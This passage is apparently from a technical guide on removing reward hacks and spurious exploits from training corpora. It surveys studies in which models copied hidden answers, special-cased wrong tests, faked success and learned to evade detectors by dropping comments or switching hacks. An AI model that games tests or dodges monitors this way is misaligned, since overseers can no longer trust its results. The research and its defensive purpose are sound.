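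Suppose the judge flags 12% of the corpus and has a 5% false-alarm rate. The contamination rate is about 9% if the judge catches 82% of spurious examples, and 18% if it catches 44%. The raw 12% is wrong in both cases. When contamination is about 1%, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and a small error in the false-alarm rate can throw the estimate off by more than the contamination itself.

The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to measure because nobody has a complete list of the spurious examples. AISI estimated its monitor's miss rate using cases of cheating that people had already found. This is a sensible start, but the true miss rate is probably higher because the estimate leaves out cases that both people and the monitor missed. A builder can test human reviewers similarly by mixing known spurious examples, unlabeled, into the audit. PoC-Gym's simulated vulnerabilities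 would make a demanding test.

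## Removing, relabelling or training around flagged examples

Builders usually delete whatever an audit flags. This is clearly right for a program that only printed a success message. But deletion also discards real attacks that have the wrong label, and it leaves in the false examples that the audit missed.

### Deleting with an imperfect filter

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured how much filter quality matters in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics problems whose ID numbers were secretly the correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to copy the ID while writing reasoning that looked genuine. The researchers stopped this training partway, sampled new answers to the training problems, kept the correct ones, filtered out suspected hacks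 and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They did the same with programming problems that had the solution in the prompt.

The researchers used a counterfactual test to identify hacks. They replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and ran the model again. If the model was right only with the correct hint, they counted its original answer as a hack. This resembles replay with a new flag, except that the model has to solve the problem again.

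The first of the two filters compared is TRACE, from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the dataset of the same name. It is based on the assumption that a hack takes less reasoning than a solution. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. A model that copied the answer can often still give it when most of the reasoning is missing.

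The second filter, GRIFT, looks at how training on each example would change the model:

1. It computes the example's gradient, which is the direction in which training would move the model's parameters. To save time, it uses small add-on modules in five layers and compresses the result to 1,024 numbers.
2. It sorts these "fingerprints" into two clusters.
3. A strong language model reads the 16 examples nearest the centre of each cluster. The cluster with more honest examples becomes the clean one.
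4. Each example gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved without relying on a hint.

| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection of correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Correct answers filtered with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Correct answers filtered with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

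In mathematics, 88% of the examples GRIFT kept passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Even with the better filter, 12% of the remaining examples were false. Models trained without any hints reached 48.4% in mathematics and 36.5% in programming, so filtering recovered only part of the loss.

In programming, fine-tuning on randomly or poorly filtered data gave worse results than not fine-tuning. The test had only 271 problems, so the drop from 19.6% to 15.9% is about ten problems and could be chance. But the model's accuracy with the hint available also suggests that the poorly filtered data did harm, by teaching the model to rely more on hints. That accuracy rose from 49.5% to 54.6% after random selection and to 67.2% after TRACE, but fell to 32.8% after GRIFT.

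GRIFT may not work as well on an exploit corpus. Its accuracy dropped once hacks exceeded 90% of the examples, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. A corpus with 2% contamination is just as unbalanced in the other direction. The model that labels the clusters can also overestimate how many examples are honest. In the programming experiments, it labelled 94–100% of the examples it read from the clean cluster as honest, while the counterfactual test put the honest share at only 55–59%. GRIFT also needs access to a model's weights, so it can't be used with teachers available only through an API.

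### Whether perfect deletion is enough

A model can learn to cheat even from a perfectly filtered corpus. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to special-case the wrong one. A system prompt urged the model to do this if necessary, and 28% of its answers did.

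The team sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and used a judge to remove any remaining hacks. Azarbal then checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest examples. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these with the original system prompt, it hacked less on new problems of the same kind. But it hacked significantly more than the baseline when they fine-tuned it on the same answers without the prompt.

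Their explanation is that the surviving reasoning still carries the tendency. Half of the honest examples mention the tests, 32% include a stated intention to pass them, and 20% include a remark that one is wrong. A student trained with the prompt learns to discuss these things when it is urged to pass, while one trained without it learns to raise them unasked and sometimes then acts on them.

The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o, so the effect can't come entirely from hidden patterns in a model's output that only a closely related model picks up. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, training without the prompt reduced hacking, but by less than training with it. The team did not train a model on the final answers alone, which would test more directly whether the reasoning is responsible.

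The harm came from changing the prompt between sampling and training, so the result doesn't show that deletion fails in general. A builder can avoid the problem by sampling honest examples with a neutral prompt. The 1,216 honest solutions in Terminal Wrench would be risky to use, because the agents that wrote them had instructions to cheat. A builder who can't resample could discard examples whose reasoning dwells on the verifier, though this is untested.

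### Correcting the label

Relabelling suits an example that contains a real attack on a flaw other than the one in its label. Most of the 206 ExploitGym runs that captured a flag by another path would be useful training data if each were labelled with the flaw it exploited.

The builder has to change the task description as well as the label, because the student learns to produce the attack from that description. The new description may not fit the start of the trajectory, for example if the agent studied one flaw for an hour before switching to another. A similar technique in reinforcement learning, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) describes a version for language-model agents that cuts long trajectories into segments and writes a new task for each,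 but doesn't use it, partly because the new tasks can drift away from the original one.

When a model relabels an exploit, the main danger is that it invents a plausible description of the wrong flaw, replacing one false label with another. Running the exploit on a build with the newly named flaw patched would catch this, but it takes a lot of work if nobody has written a patch. If the flaw was previously unknown and the software is in use, the builder also needs to report it before releasing the corpus. Using the looser label "achieved unauthorised code execution" takes less work.

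Labelling attempted and successful shortcuts separately also helps when training a detector on a corpus of reward hacks. *HackTrace* compared detectors by AUC (the chance that a hack outscores a non-hack) within each programming problem, where random guessing scores 0.5. When agents could edit the tests, detectors trained to recognise successful hacks had an AUC of only 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts, while those trained on attempts scored 0.96 or higher. The labels for successful hacks put failed attempts in the same class as honest work, and most attempts failed.

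### Excluding bad steps from the training loss

Sometimes only part of a trajectory is bad, such as a fruitless search for a walkthrough before a real attack. The builder can keep the whole trajectory but stop the student from learning to reproduce the search. If ℓ(*i*, *t*) is the ordinary training loss on step *t* of trajectory *i*, the new loss is

*L* = Σᵢ Σₜ *w*(*i*, *t*) · ℓ(*i*, *t*),

where *w* is 0 for a bad step and 1 for any other. The student still sees the bad step as context for what follows.

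Slinko and colleagues developed this method, step rejection fine-tuning, to make use of failed attempts to repair software. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark the harmful steps in the failed ones. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on several versions of the data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

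| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Successful trajectories only | 30.9% |
| All trajectories, every step counted | 28.5% |
| All trajectories, harmful steps excluded from failed runs | 32.2% |
| All trajectories, harmful steps excluded from every run | 29.4% |

The gain over ordinary rejection sampling is 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. That is modest, since two training runs with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points on average. Marking the trajectories cost $660, or 13 cents each, so marking CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories would cost about $64 at the same rate.

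The last row matters most for exploit corpora, which consist of accepted runs. Also excluding steps from the successful runs made the result worse. The critic may have caused this, because it had to compare each step with a hypothetical shortest solution. It found only 28% of the steps people had marked as harmful, and 40% of the steps it flagged were false alarms. A builder who excludes only specific actions, such as searches for the challenge's name, should make fewer mistakes.

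If the bad step supplied the answer, this method doesn't help and the whole example should be removed. For instance, if the search did find a walkthrough, excluding the search from the loss leaves the walkthrough in the context, and the student still learns to follow instructions that it won't have on a new task.

### Stating the shortcut in the training prompt

Another option is to keep a hack in the training data and change its prompt to ask for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on short Python problems. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. In the inoculated version, each training prompt included an instruction to write code that works only on that test. The researchers removed this instruction before testing the model on new problems.

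The idea is that a model learns less about how to behave by default if the prompt already accounts for the behaviour. Every inoculated model hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained with ordinary prompts. Even when all the training examples were hacks, two of the four instructions produced a model that solved more problems than it had before training. When half were hacks and half were correct solutions, all four instructions did. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from using a different prompt in training.

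The method takes almost no extra work, and the builder doesn't need to know which examples are hacks. Wichers and colleagues added the instruction to every example. In separate tests on clean data, they found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, but one of the models trained this way became worse at following instructions in general.

However, the wording of the instruction matters a lot. In a related experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most often produces the bad behaviour before training. How often an instruction did so predicted its success moderately to strongly in four settings (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90), but this test did not help with the Qwen model, which did not follow any of the instructions before training.

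Inoculation can also hide a behaviour instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a "malicious, evil assistant". These models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. Builders who use inoculation should test the student with a range of prompts. For an exploit of the wrong vulnerability, an accurate label is simpler and leaves no behaviour to suppress.

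### Gradient routing

Gradient routing puts what the model learns from flagged examples into parameters that the builder later deletes. GRAFT, the version in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the model's original parameters fixed and adds two small sets of new ones, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.

- Flagged examples update only the forget adapter.
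- Most other examples update both adapters.
- A random 1% of the unflagged examples update only the retain adapter, with the forget adapter switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.

After training, the builder removes the forget adapter, hoping it has also absorbed the unflagged hacks, since they resemble the flagged ones.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on Terminal Wrench trajectories, half of which were hacks. They flagged only a fifth of the hacks, chosen at random, so hacks made up about 44% of the unflagged data. They compared GRAFT with several alternatives, including "oracle filtering", which uses the true labels to delete every hack. They evaluated the resulting models on 99 new tasks with known loopholes.

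When the prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did. The untrained model and the one trained after oracle filtering both cheated on about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT and oracle models solved about the same share of tasks correctly. A model with both adapters trained on everything and one then removed cheated on about 80% of tasks, so the routing was responsible for the difference. Oracle filtering kept the model from learning new hacks, but the model still cheated on request about as often as before.

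With an ordinary prompt, the advantage is much less clear. Most methods, including inoculation prompting, led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Cheating was more common after either training on all the data or deleting only the flagged hacks, so deletion achieves little when an audit finds only a fifth of the hacks.

These results come from one training run per method, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The flags were a random sample of the hacks, while a real judge tends to miss particular kinds. If the missed hacks have little in common with the flagged ones, the forget adapter may not absorb them. It can also absorb useful skills, which are lost when the builder deletes it. The adapters are small, adding about 0.4% to the model's parameters, but GRAFT needs custom training code and open weights.

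### Detectors inside the training loop

A detector that works well in an audit can fail once training rewards a model for avoiding it. *HackTrace* showed this with a simple text classifier based on which words appear in the code, subtracting the classifier's score from the reward during reinforcement learning. The classifier's AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than hacks. By then the model had mostly stopped writing comments, and 339 of its 344 hacks scored below 0.5. Cheating had returned and appeared in 46% of passing solutions.

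Other detectors worked better. A classifier that used the code's structure and any test values copied into the code still had an AUC of 0.98 after 240 steps, and only 1.2% of passing solutions were hacks. A detector that read the model's internal states, and was not used in the text classifier's training run, flagged 96% of the hacks that the text classifier missed. A detector is probably safer to use as a penalty if the model can't change the detector's score without changing the behaviour being detected.

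Ward and colleagues found a similar problem on the Countdown puzzles, using a monitor that recognised only one kind of hack. When they penalised that hack, the model stopped using it and instead removed a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts. Anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the model had stopped hacking. GRAFT used the same monitor without changing the reward, and hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero.

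Repeated rejection sampling can produce the same effect without any penalty. Suppose 10% of accepted runs are spurious, and a judge always catches four fifths of them and always misses the rest. Deleting the flagged runs leaves a corpus that is 2.2% spurious. If the student reproduces that corpus and becomes the next teacher, every spurious run in the next round will be of the kind the judge misses. The judge will flag nothing, even though 2.2% of the corpus is still spurious. Builders should therefore keep at least one detector or a manual audit that never influences which examples the student trains on.

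### A worked example

Suppose a builder has 500 accepted exploits of known vulnerabilities and an audit flags 47 of them.

| What the audit found | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One task has a readable copy of the flag, and every accepted run copied it | 20 | Delete them, repair the task and sample it again |
| The attack is real but uses a different flaw from the one named | 12 | Relabel those that a patched build confirms and delete the rest |
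| The program faked its success, in 15 different tasks | 15 | Delete them, repair the verifier and re-run every remaining example |

The leaky task is the easiest to deal with because one repair removes the cause. If tests on patched builds confirm that eight of the 12 mislabelled attacks are real exploits, the corpus keeps eight examples that a simple filter would have removed.

The faked successes need the most care, though they are fewer than the copied flags. They come from many tasks, so the weakness is probably in the shared verifier. The audit probably missed some of them. If it caught 82%, about three remain among the 461 examples left after the deletions. That is under 1%, but the same trick would pass on almost any task, and reinforcement learning with the old verifier could make it common. Re-running the corpus under the repaired verifier should find most of the ones the audit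 missed. Gradient routing would be a poor substitute, because 15 flagged examples are probably too few to train a forget adapter. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, flagged hacks made up a tenth of the training data.
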